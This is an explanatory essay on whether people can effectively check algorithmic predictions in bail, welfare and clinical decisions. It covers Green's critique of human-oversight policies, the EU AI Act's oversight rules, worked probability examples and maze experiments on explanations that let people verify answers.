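# Checking an algorithm's prediction and making one's own: why checking can be harder, and what tests before deployment can show

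## The claim that checking a prediction is harder than making one

Many public institutions use algorithms to make predictions about individuals and leave the final decision to a member of staff. This arrangement, usually called human oversight, is meant to provide the algorithm's accuracy and consistency while a person catches its mistakes. Courts use it for bail and sentencing, child-protection agencies for choosing which families to investigate, and welfare offices for deciding who receives help.

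At a bail hearing in the United States, for example, the judge has the defendant's file, which lists the current charge and earlier arrests, and a risk score. The score is a statistical model's estimate, based on data on past defendants, of how likely this defendant is to be arrested again if released. If the score is high, the judge may follow it or set it aside, and to choose well must decide whether it is right about this defendant. Nothing in the file can confirm that, because any new arrest would happen after the hearing.

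Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, partly because evaluating an algorithm's prediction is "more difficult than simply making a prediction on one's own". He reasons that agencies buy algorithms because they predict more accurately than staff do, but then ask the same staff to check the predictions. When a judge disagrees with the algorithm's score, the disagreement does not show which of them is mistaken, and if the agency was right to buy the algorithm, it will more often be the judge. The judge usually cannot trace how the model arrived at the score either. Green doubts that training or explanations can make people able to do this. Training weakens automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine, without removing it, and in some of the studies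 he cites, explanations made people trust recommendations more even when the recommendations were wrong.

Green argues for the claim but does not report an experiment comparing people who made predictions with people who checked them. His evidence is that people check badly. In experiments, including his own with Chen on laypeople in 2019, participants were typically wrong about when to depart from an algorithm. London police officers using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Judges in several American jurisdictions often detained defendants despite recommendations to release them, which Green counts as a harmful use of discretion. However, one of his sources, an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

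Bad checking does not prove that checking is the harder task, because people predict badly too. Green also accepts that algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate even if they are bad at deciding when to reject it. A judge might do better with an algorithm's score than without it and still be bad at catching its errors. "Harder" can mean that a task takes more effort or that people succeed at it less often, and most of what Green cites concerns the second.

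### An older argument about control rooms

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) made this argument about industrial process plants before it was applied to risk scores. In these plants, automatic controllers had taken over work that operators used to do by hand. Owners installed a controller because it could do the job better than the operator, then asked the operator to monitor whether it was working properly.

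Bainbridge saw two difficulties in checking the computer. The operator needs to know what correct behaviour would look like, which is hard in a batch process whose temperatures and pressures have to follow a planned course. The computer also decides faster than the operator and takes more factors into account, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the owners brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate, the operator has no sound standard for judging them, and so has what Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

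Bainbridge also described a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer assistance. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work. She thought that if a person must follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should decide by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if a different method would be technically more efficient.

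Not all of this applies to a courtroom. Bainbridge's argument relies partly on the finding that nobody can keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens, and partly on the fact that manual skills fade without practice. A judge deals with one defendant at a time and may know something about the defendant that was not in the model's data. That possibility is the main basis for a reply to Green, since a less accurate predictor with different information can sometimes correct a more accurate one. The problem of the missing standard still applies, because the judge has no better forecast to compare the score with.

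### Three tasks that go by the name of evaluation

People speak of "evaluating an algorithm" when they mean quite different jobs, and Green's claim is about only one of them.

At the bail hearing, the judge has to assess a single prediction. Green uses the term "human oversight" only for this kind of task. He defines it as human judgement at the moment when an algorithm produces a specific prediction or decision, and distinguishes it from public task forces and other ways of governing algorithms.

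An analyst can measure a model's average accuracy, called its standalone accuracy, by running the model on past cases with known outcomes and counting how often it was right. The analyst doesn't need to be able to forecast any defendant's rearrest to do this. The figure is useful to an agency choosing between models, but a judge can't use it to identify which of tomorrow's scores are wrong.

To test how well people decide when they use the model, researchers give judges, nurses or caseworkers a set of cases, some with the algorithm's prediction and some without, and compare their decisions with the right answers. Tests of people and algorithm together before an agency adopts the algorithm work this way. Because the researchers already have the answers, they don't need to forecast better than the participants or the model. Green can therefore hold that checking a single prediction is very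 hard and still recommend testing whether people can do it.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between real-time and systemic oversight. Real-time oversight includes a radiologist correcting an AI-written report on one patient, while systemic oversight includes a designer watching for a decline in a model's performance over many cases and retraining it. A hospital could be good at systemic oversight while its radiologists miss errors in individual reports.

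### Terms for what people do with advice

An *independent judgement* is a prediction a person makes without seeing the algorithm's prediction for that case. Under *reviewed advice*, the person sees the algorithm's prediction and accepts, changes or rejects it. Some designs combine the two by having the person make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's prediction. Green lists this among the more promising ways to improve oversight.

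An *override* is a final decision that departs from what the algorithm recommended. By counting overrides, an agency can learn how often staff disagree with the algorithm, but not whether they were right to. *Overreliance* is accepting wrong advice, as when a judge detains a defendant because of a mistaken high score. *Underreliance* is rejecting right advice. Both can occur in the same court, and a measure that reduces one can increase the other. For example, judges who are warned that the score is often wrong may reject accurate scores along with mistaken ones.

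*Automation bias* is the tendency to defer to an automated system and look less closely at the case oneself. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, and errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. Automation bias is only one cause of overreliance. A judge can also accept a mistaken score after studying the file carefully, because nothing in it reveals the mistake.

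*Complementary performance* means that a person and an algorithm together do better than either does alone. An algorithm can help people without meeting this standard. If judges alone are right in 60 cases out of 100, an algorithm's score alone in 70, and judges with the score in 65, the score has helped the judges but is still more accurate without them. Gaube and colleagues call complementary performance synergy and treat it as the most ambitious aim of oversight. They rank it above error detection, which requires only that people notice inadequate outputs and decide whether to override them.

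### What policies ask for, and what Green would add

The question matters in practice because governments have made human oversight a legal condition for using algorithms. Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about two disputed kinds of risk assessment in the United States. Twenty of the 41 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the European Union's data protection law does. Another 14 stress that a human must keep discretion over the decision. The remaining seven require "meaningful" human involvement, and describe this as including the authority to disagree with the algorithm, an understanding of how it works, and attention to all the relevant information.

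In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts arrest within two years, when sentencing. The court acknowledged the score's flaws and relied on judges to use their discretion when considering it. It also upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, since a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence can't improve sentencing and therefore has no use.

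Several of the policies in the survey required an agency or vendor to assess an algorithm's accuracy and fairness in advance, but none required a test of people working with the algorithm before it was adopted. Green found the policies by searching recent legislation, academic work and news reports, so the finding covers only those he located, up to about 2021.

His remedy reverses the burden of proof. An agency should presume that human oversight will not work until it has evidence that it does. It would first have to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and Green would rule some uses out however well people performed. For the rest he proposes tests in a fixed order:

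1. Developers study laypeople using the algorithm in a laboratory setting, for instance through an online platform. Such studies are fast and cheap, put nobody at risk, and can show where the collaboration breaks down.
2. Developers and agencies study practitioners in the laboratory, trying out the designs that worked best with laypeople. The agency should adopt the algorithm only if these results suggest that it will improve decisions and that staff can carry out the oversight expected of them.
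3. After adoption, the agency keeps monitoring, for example by recording overrides and checking them for racial disparities. Green cites evidence that judges' use of risk scores changes over time, which a test before adoption cannot capture.

Before adoption, the agency would also publish its justification and submit it for public review and approval. Green concedes that an agency could skip laypeople and test only practitioners. He starts with laypeople because researchers can recruit many more of them. He expects their behaviour to resemble experts' only in some respects. He says that what counts as an improvement depends on the setting, with accuracy and fairness as the common measures.

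### The European Union's rule

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, contains the best-known legal oversight duty. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. For certain systems that identify people by biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

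Article 14 does not specify a test of whether overseers catch errors. While the Act was still a proposal, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine called for mandatory randomised trials of human oversight as part of the approval process for high-risk systems, but Article 14 as adopted does not require them. Rules for particular sectors, such as medical devices, may require more.

The word "effectively" does not specify how a company would prove that it complies. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two possible methods. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm that overseers have been trained and told about automation bias, and that a stop button exists. A company could pass every check while its overseers miss most of the errors. Alternatively, researchers could have overseers monitor a system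 for a set period and record whether they detect faulty outputs and override them correctly. This tests whether oversight is effective, but it costs more, requires expertise in experiments with people, and may produce results that don't apply to other workplaces. It is also unclear how often a company should repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues expect some combination of the two methods, and warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant.

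DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards institute's edition of a draft European standard on human oversight, has a clause titled "Testing for automation bias". It is unclear from the title who would have to run such a test, or whether the participants must be the people who will use the system. The draft was open for public comment until 7 October 2026.

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 14. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that other EU rules already regulate.

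## What a person must know to correct a more accurate predictor

A worked example with invented figures shows how far Green's argument holds before any evidence about real people comes in. Suppose that a person answers a yes/no question correctly in 70% of cases and an algorithm does so in 85%. The question might be whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that the algorithm is no more likely to be wrong in the cases the person gets wrong than in the others. Out of 100 cases, the average result is:

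| | Algorithm right | Algorithm wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 59.5 | 10.5 |
| Person wrong | 25.5 | 4.5 |

The person and the algorithm disagree in 36 cases (25.5 + 10.5). With only two possible answers, one of them must be right whenever they disagree, and the algorithm is right in 25.5 of the 36, or 71%. Someone who knows only that their answer differs from the algorithm's should therefore accept the algorithm's.

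When the person and the algorithm disagree, the odds start at 2.43 to 1 in the algorithm's favour (25.5 to 10.5). By Bayes' rule, the person should override the algorithm only if they have further evidence that is more than 2.43 times as likely to turn up when the algorithm is wrong as when it is right. For example, suppose the algorithm predicts rearrest, and a judge who disagrees notices that the defendant has a steady job. If, in such disagreements, 30% of the defendants scored wrongly have steady jobs, compared with 20% of those scored correctly, the job is evidence against the score, but only by 1.5 to 1, so the judge should still follow the score.

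The person's confidence can also count as evidence. Suppose they are right in 90% of the cases where they feel sure, while the algorithm is right in 85% of those cases, the same as elsewhere. When they feel sure and the algorithm disagrees, they will be right about 61% of the time and should override the algorithm. This works only if the person is more accurate when they feel sure, and more accurate than the algorithm in those cases.

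### How accurate the final decisions are

Let h be the person's accuracy and m the machine's. Let H be the share of correct opposing advice that the person accepts, and F the share of wrong opposing advice that they accept. Under reviewed advice a final decision can be right in three ways: both were right from the start, the person was right and rejected wrong advice, or the person was wrong and accepted correct advice. Adding these up gives the formula that Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use for final accuracy:

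P = hm + h(1 − m)(1 − F) + (1 − h)mH

It assumes that people keep their answer when the algorithm agrees with it.

In the example, suppose a person who disagrees with the algorithm accepts its advice 80% of the time when it is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. Their final answers are correct in 59.5 + 6.3 + 20.4 = 86.2% of cases, slightly better than the algorithm alone. If they accept 60% of the wrong advice instead, the result is 84.1%, and the agency would have done better to let the algorithm decide. Both results are far above the 70% the person gets right unaided. Someone who always knew which side to take would reach 95.5%. In the other 4.5% of cases, the person and the algorithm are both wrong and agree, so the person has no disagreement to alert them to the error.

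Whether the pair beats the algorithm depends only on the overrides. With F at 0.4, the person makes 6.3 correct overrides and 5.1 wrong ones per 100 cases. With F at 0.6, the correct ones fall to 4.2 and the wrong ones stay at 5.1. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove a general result in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* If the algorithm is more accurate than the person, and people never abandon an answer on which both agree, the pair outperforms both members exactly when correct overrides outnumber wrong ones. In the example, the person must therefore reject wrong opposing advice at more than 2.43 times the rate at which they reject correct opposing advice, the same figure as before.

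### Discrimination and general acceptance

Discrimination is a person's ability to tell the algorithm's correct predictions from its incorrect ones, which is different from a general readiness to accept advice. A person with no discrimination accepts correct and incorrect opposing advice at the same rate. In the example, their accuracy rises linearly from 70% if they accept no opposing advice to 85% if they accept all of it. They can never do better than the algorithm, and each override lowers their expected accuracy.

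Berger and colleagues separate discrimination from general acceptance using signal detection theory, a method for analysing how people pick out a signal from noise. In this model, each piece of opposing advice seems more or less credible to a person, who accepts it if its credibility is above some cut-off. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the average credibility of correct advice and that of wrong advice, measured in standard deviations. The cut-off, written c, represents general acceptance. A campaign urging staff to trust the system, or to be wary of it, may move the cut-off without changing d′.

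The reviewer who accepts 80% of correct and 40% of wrong opposing advice has a d′ of about 1.1. If the credibility of correct and wrong advice follows two normal curves of equal width, as is usually assumed, this reviewer could do better still by lowering the cut-off for accepting advice. The best cut-off accepts 91% of the correct advice and 60% of the wrong advice, which raises final accuracy to 86.9% even though the reviewer catches fewer of the algorithm's errors. The second reviewer, who accepts 60% of the wrong advice, has a d′ of about 0.6 and could reach only 85.3% with the best cut-off, by accepting almost all opposing advice.

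The share of errors that people catch is therefore a poor measure of their checking by itself. Researchers who show participants only wrong advice can measure F but not H, so they cannot distinguish a reviewer who recognizes errors from one who rejects everything. People often reject too much advice. Berger and colleagues found that people accepted only 34% of correct opposing advice and 20% of wrong opposing advice. Those rates would give an accuracy of 76.6% in the example.

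Campagner and colleagues looked for the same pattern in seven sets of clinical decisions, including readings of knee scans, ECGs and endoscopy videos. In each set, clinicians gave their own diagnosis, saw one from an AI system (in most cases a simulated one), and then made a final decision. In three of the seven, the final decisions were more accurate than both the clinicians' first diagnoses and the AI's. The clinicians had been slightly more accurate than the AI to begin with in those three. In the other four, the AI was more accurate at the start, and the clinicians' final decisions were worse than the AI's alone. On the knee scans, radiologists overrode the AI correctly 202 times and wrongly 238 times, and their final accuracy was 77%, compared with the AI's 80%. On one of the endoscopy tasks, clinicians fell just short of the AI, with 336 correct overrides and 350 wrong ones.

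Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their own counts better fit the explanation that clinicians relied on the AI too little. In the four failures, clinicians whose first answer was wrong kept it in 59% to 84% of the cases where the AI had correctly contradicted them. A more accurate AI also leaves fewer errors to correct and more chances to overrule it wrongly, so the condition is harder to meet even if people behave as before. Nobody varied the AI's accuracy within a task, so the seven datasets cannot show whether a stronger AI changes how clinicians behave.

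### When both make the same mistakes

Independent errors were a generous assumption. A judge and a statistical model that both rely on a defendant's record will tend to go wrong together when the record is misleading. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the standard formula for how often this happens. If the person's error rate is a, the machine's is b and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both are wrong in a share of cases equal to

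ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

The next table applies it to the example, with the accuracies still at 70% and 85%. The last column is for the better of the two reviewers, who accepts opposing advice 80% of the time when it is correct and 40% of the time when it is wrong.

| Correlation of errors | Cases in disagreement | Algorithm right when they disagree | Best possible accuracy | Reviewer's accuracy |
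|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.28 (never both wrong) | 45% | 67% | 100% | 88.0% |
| 0 | 36% | 71% | 95.5% | 86.2% |
| 0.3 | 26% | 79% | 90.6% | 84.2% |
| 0.64 (person wrong whenever the algorithm is) | 15% | 100% | 85% | 82.0% |

A modest correlation of 0.3 between a reviewer's errors and the algorithm's is enough to make a reviewer who had improved the algorithm's predictions worsen them instead, even if the reviewer discriminates just as well as before. When the two disagree, the odds that the algorithm is right rise from 2.43:1 to 3.7:1. Even if they never made the same mistake, the algorithm would be right in two out of three disagreements, because it makes half as many errors as the reviewer.

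A person's reason for overriding a prediction is also weaker when it rests on information the model has already used. If a judge doubts a defendant's low risk score because of earlier arrests, and the score already reflects those arrests, the judge is counting them twice.

Guo and colleagues go further and argue that, above a certain correlation, no method of combining two predictors' answers and confidence levels can beat the better predictor. Their formula for this threshold is exact only for equally accurate predictors that do little better than chance. For the pair in the example, it gives 1.48, which sets no usable limit because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

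A person often doesn't know how good the algorithm is, a difficulty that the example leaves out. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider someone who knows how their own forecasts relate to the truth and to the algorithm's forecasts, but not how closely the algorithm's forecasts follow the truth. If this person knew all of these relationships, they could use any new information in the algorithm's forecast. If they know only that the algorithm is at least somewhat informative, they can still find a rule that guarantees an improvement on their own forecast, as long as the two sets of errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. If the errors are positively correlated, a guarantee requires the algorithm to be more informative or the person's own forecasts to be noisier, in proportion to the overlap in errors. This is a lower standard than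 complementary performance, because the person only has to improve on their own forecasts.

To see which situation is more common, Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, which newer models have since replaced. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.96 on 7,383 human forecasts from a public forecasting benchmark, and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. Some correlation is unavoidable, because both people and models make errors on outcomes that nobody could have foreseen. Byun and Wilder also tried prompts that told the model to argue against the consensus or to look for what people had missed. Only one combination of prompt and task made the correlation negative, and the gain in accuracy was small.

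### Why confidence does not settle who is right

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) shows that following whichever predictor is more confident, the person or the algorithm, can fail even when both express their confidence perfectly. The paper assumes that each predictor gives calibrated probabilities, meaning that of all the cases to which it gives a 90% chance, 90% turn out positive. A fixed rule then turns the two probabilities into a yes or a no. The paper proves that any such rule, unless it practically always follows the same predictor, will in some situations be less accurate than either predictor alone. This applies to averaging the probabilities as well as to following the more confident predictor.

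Calibration describes all the cases that receive a given probability, but a reviewer needs to know about the ones in dispute. Suppose a judge is 90% sure in each of 100 cases and is right in 90 of them. If the algorithm disagrees in ten cases, the judge's calibration is the same whether those are the ten that the judge got wrong or ten that the judge got right.

The theorem concerns what can be guaranteed, so it does not show that combining predictions usually fails. Peng and colleagues describe two ways around it. The first requires the two predictors to be independent, which the worked example assumed but no agency can take for granted. The second requires a record of both predictors' answers and the outcomes, from which someone can learn which predictor tends to be right in each kind of disagreement. The theorem also leaves one exception. A calibrated predictor who is completely certain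 is always right, so one party can safely make the decisions while the other corrects only obvious mistakes, where it is completely certain and not just 95% sure.

### How many cases it takes to learn where an algorithm fails

A judge would find it hard to build up such a record from experience. If the score gives a defendant a 20% chance of rearrest and the police arrest the defendant again, the forecast may still have been correct, because this should happen to one in five defendants with that score.

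The judge therefore has to learn from groups of cases. Suppose the algorithm is right for 85% of older defendants and 80% of younger ones, and the judge wants to detect the difference. At the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real difference), this takes about 900 cases in each group. That number comes from multiplying 7.85, a constant set by those two standards, by the sum of the variances, 0.85 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.20, and dividing by the squared difference, 0.05². If the judge already knew the 85% figure for certain, about 430 younger defendants would be enough.

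Few people who use a score will see 1,800 cases of two such kinds and learn how each one turned out. A judge never finds out whether a detained defendant would have been arrested again if released. Byun and Wilder also note that models change constantly, so some of a user's experience may be with a version no longer in use.

Learning that the algorithm is generally better is much easier than learning when to reject its advice. In the worked example, it would take about 43 disagreements with known outcomes, or roughly 120 cases, to establish that the algorithm is right in more than half of disagreements. An attentive user could discover fairly soon that they should accept more advice, but still not know after years which advice to reject.

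### Predicting first and then comparing

A reviewer can always make an independent judgement first and then look at the algorithm's answer. Checking would then take only a moment longer than predicting, which seems to refute Green's claim. Also, on a yes/no question, deciding whether the algorithm's answer is right is the same as answering the question, and the reviewer can also see the algorithm's answer, which someone working alone cannot.

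The objection is correct about effort, and comparing the two predictions is also informative. In the example with independent errors, the reviewer and the algorithm agree in 64 cases out of 100, and when they agree they are right 93% of the time. But in 4.5 of those cases both are wrong, so the comparison misses 30% of the algorithm's errors. In the other 36 cases, the reviewer doesn't know who is right. To do better than the 85% they would reach by always deferring to the algorithm, the reviewer needs further evidence about the case, and making a prediction first does not supply it.

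Green's claim is therefore too broad. Seeing a better predictor's answer makes it easier for a person to get the final answer right, because they can simply accept it. Improving on that answer is harder than predicting, because a person who would be right 70% of the time alone must now beat the algorithm's 85%. Human oversight policies require this harder task when they rely on a person to catch the algorithm's mistakes.

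Having reviewers predict first is still useful to the agency. If it stores their preliminary answers and later adds the outcomes, it will have the joint record that Peng and colleagues say is needed. It can then learn from hundreds of people's cases what no single reviewer could.

### When a person can correct the algorithm

The argument depends on the algorithm being more accurate. If the figures are reversed, with the person at 85% and the algorithm at 70%, the person is right in 71% of disagreements, and disagreeing is reason enough to override the algorithm. An algorithm that is more accurate overall may still be less accurate than an experienced caseworker for one uncommon type of family, and the caseworker should overrule it there if they can recognise the type.

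A person can also have information that the model lacks. The standard example comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinical judgement with statistical formulas in the 1950s. A formula may predict very well whether a man will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg will do better. The broken leg isn't in the formula, yet it is far stronger evidence than 2.43 to 1, and nobody needs 900 cases to learn that it makes the trip unlikely.

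Most of what people notice about a case is weaker evidence than that. Campagner and colleagues treat Meehl's idea as the condition that the person is sometimes right where the algorithm is wrong. In the worked example, this happens in 10.5 cases out of 100, yet a reviewer can still lower the accuracy. To raise it, the reviewer must also find real exceptions more often than they imagine them.

Iakovlev and Liang (2024), in *The Value of Context*, study how much it generally helps to pick out the facts that matter in a particular case. In their model, an algorithm sees a large, fixed set of facts about everyone, while a human evaluator sees fewer facts, chosen for each individual through conversation. They assume that this conversation brings out the most helpful facts possible. Even so, the expected advantage of choosing facts this way shrinks towards zero as the number of possible facts grows,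 provided that nobody knows beforehand which ones matter. If the aim is accuracy, and the human sees 10% of the facts while the algorithm sees 90%, the algorithm is already the better choice with only 14 facts in all. The result doesn't apply to a broken leg, because everyone knows in advance what it means. The model also leaves out information that only the human can obtain, which is often the reason for involving a person.

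A few judges seem to have useful information of this kind. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges in their study of bail decisions did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. In the working-paper version, the other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes evidence from 62 judges on what may set the successful ones apart. When researchers gave a statistical model additional information about the cases, it became better at predicting the decisions of the judges who outperformed the algorithm and worse at predicting those of the others. The better judges may be picking out the relevant parts of that information, but the sample is small.

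The disagreement arithmetic also applies only to yes/no answers. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that two numerical estimates can be averaged, and that a person and an algorithm choosing among several categories may settle on one that neither proposed at first. Averaging doesn't require deciding who was right, but the weights matter. If the person's typical error is twice the algorithm's and the errors are independent, a simple average has a typical error about 12% larger than the algorithm's. Giving the algorithm four times the person's weight makes the typical error about 11% smaller than the algorithm's.

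A person who can confirm the answer directly doesn't need any of these calculations. For example, anyone who can multiply can check a proposed factorisation of a large number without knowing how to find one.

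## Mazes and rearrest forecasts: which answers can be checked

The usual view in computing is that checking an answer is often far easier than producing it, which is close to the opposite of Green's view. Factorisation is a standard example. Nobody can practically recover two 1,000-digit primes from their product, and the security of the internet depends on this, according to the blog post *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024). *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, an essay on AI, adds sudoku puzzles, which take many attempts to solve but little effort to check, and sites like Instagram, which take a team of engineers years to build, although anyone can quickly see whether they work.

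If this holds, an unreliable AI system can still be useful as long as someone checks its output. Suppose a system has a one-in-ten chance of solving a puzzle on each independent attempt, and a person can recognise a correct solution in five seconds. On average, the person will have a solution after ten attempts, or 50 seconds of checking, even if they could never have solved the puzzle themselves. They don't need to know how accurate the system is or how it works. The rules of the puzzle give them the standard that Bainbridge's operators lacked.

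The gap between solving and checking varies widely from task to task, however. A visitor can see that a website loads, but not that it will withstand every possible attack. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found similar variation when AI models did the checking. In a task about reading frames, which determine how a cell translates a genetic sequence into protein, the models almost never produced a valid answer, yet several could tell valid candidates from invalid ones. On networks of electrical resistors, models that failed to solve the problem also made systematic mistakes when checking a proposed answer.

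### What a highlighted path proves

Someone looking for the exit of a 50-by-50 maze may go down many dead ends before reaching it. If the answer comes with a line drawn from the start to the exit, a checker only has to follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. The line is a *certificate*, which is something supplied with an answer that lets a person confirm the answer faster than they could work it out.

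The term "certificate" comes from the theory of computation. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, compare mazes with NP-complete problems, which probably take exponentially long to solve but have solutions that are quick to check. One such problem asks whether three colours are enough to colour every point in a network so that no two linked points match. Each extra point triples the number of possible colourings, but someone given a finished colouring as a certificate only has to check each link once. The comparison is loose, since a computer can solve even a large maze quickly. A certificate is useful for oversight to the extent that it saves the person work.

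A certificate of this kind can show that a solution exists, but not that none exists. A line that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that there is a path. If the line crosses a wall, there may still be another path, just as a faulty colouring doesn't rule out a correct one. The person who finds the fault must then solve the problem or ask for another attempt.

Even so, a certificate can make a weak algorithm useful. In an example from Fok and Weld, an AI system sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let people recognise when it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone can accept the correct answers and work out the rest, reaching an accuracy of 10% + 0.8 × 90% = 82%.

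### Fok and Weld's thesis

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help people and algorithms achieve complementary performance only to the extent that they let the person verify the answer. Much research on explainable AI has instead aimed to describe faithfully how a model reached its output. An explanation can be useful without being faithful, since a path drawn through a maze proves that the exit is reachable no matter how the computer found it. A faithful explanation may also fail to show that an answer is correct. The most common kind of explanation, feature importance, shows how much each fact contributed to a prediction, for example that a defendant's age raised the risk score and a steady job lowered it. A judge can learn from this which facts the model used, but not whether the police will arrest the defendant again.

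The same style of explanation can work in one task and fail in another. If an AI system answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source, the reader can verify the answer by reading that sentence. But if it classes a film review as positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest of the review. In Fok and Weld's example, the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible.

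To support the thesis, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from 25 papers and mark, for each task, whether the explanations let people verify the AI's prediction and whether the people and the AI did better together than either did alone.

| Explanation allowed checking | Complementary performance | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 5 | Mazes, trivia questions, questions about Wikipedia |
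| No | Yes, but also without explanations | 3 | Sentiment of reviews, logical reasoning |
| No | No | 21 | Rearrest, lending, income, apartment prices |

Eight of the 21 failures concern rearrest or pretrial detention (four), income (three) or lending (one). All eight used feature importance, and they include the explanations in Green and Chen's experiment on bail and loans.

The pattern is very unlikely to be chance. If the five "yes" labels in the first column had been assigned to the 29 entries at random, all five would have fallen among the eight cases of complementary performance about once in 2,100 tries. But this means little unless Fok and Weld assigned the labels without knowing the results. They worked from published studies, so they could have known the results before they classified the explanations, and they don't describe how they classified them. Two entries both involve multiple-choice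 questions about long texts, with written arguments as explanations, but Fok and Weld class only the interactive version as verifiable. Interaction may well make checking easier, but knowing which study succeeded could also have influenced the label.

A fairer test would fix the labels first. Fok and Weld suggest one in which people must say which of three exits is nearest to the start of a maze. They predict that showing only the path to the recommended exit will not produce complementary performance, because people still won't know the other two distances, but that showing the shortest paths to all three exits will.

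### The maze experiments

The maze entry in the table comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), in which Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues report five online studies with a total of 731 people. They proposed that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against the ease of accepting it. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier than solving the task.

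Participants chose the true exit of a maze from four possibilities, with a suggestion from a simulated AI. The researchers set its accuracy at 80%, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. In the first study, 340 people worked on small (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) or large (50 by 50) mazes. Half saw only the suggestion, and the other half also saw the AI's path highlighted. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. Participants practised with feedback but received none during the main task.

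The table gives the reduction in overreliance as coefficients from a statistical model, not percentage points. If an interval includes zero, the data do not show a clear effect.

| Change | Maze size | Reduction in overreliance (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path added to the suggestion | Small | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| Highlighted path added to the suggestion | Medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
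| Highlighted path added to the suggestion | Large | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Highlighted path in place of written directions | Medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| Highlighted path in place of written directions | Large | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| Bonus of 50 cents per correct maze in place of 1 cent | Large | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

The highlighted path clearly helped only in the large mazes, which took the most work to solve. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted that it would also help in the medium mazes.

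In the second study, 170 more people received the path as a list of moves, such as left, up and right, beside the maze. The list contained the same information as the highlighted line but took more effort to check, and people who had it relied on wrong suggestions about as much as those with no explanation. Fifteen people saw a version in which the path turned blue after crossing a wall. None of them accepted a wrong suggestion, but the computer had already found the error for them.

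The bonus results, from a fourth study of 114 people, show that willingness to check also depends on what is at stake. In the last study, 76 people could give up part of a 100-credit payment, worth 5 or 10 cents, for an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

The design favoured certificates because the path was always sound when the suggested exit was correct and always broken when it was wrong, which would not be true of every maze-solving program. The statistical tests also compare people who had an explanation with people who had only the suggestion. They show that easy checking reduced overreliance and that highlighting raised accuracy in the large mazes. They do not test for the complementary performance recorded in Fok and Weld's table.

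Before turning to mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues tried the idea on questions about Wikipedia passages, with the AI's answer highlighted in the text. They saw little effect and stopped early. They attribute this to people easily skimming even the longer, five-paragraph passages, which meant the highlighting saved little work. This account fits their theory, but they thought of it after seeing the results. It also suggests that an explanation that allows checking may not change behaviour unless checking takes much less effort than doing the task.

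### Explanations and sources from language models

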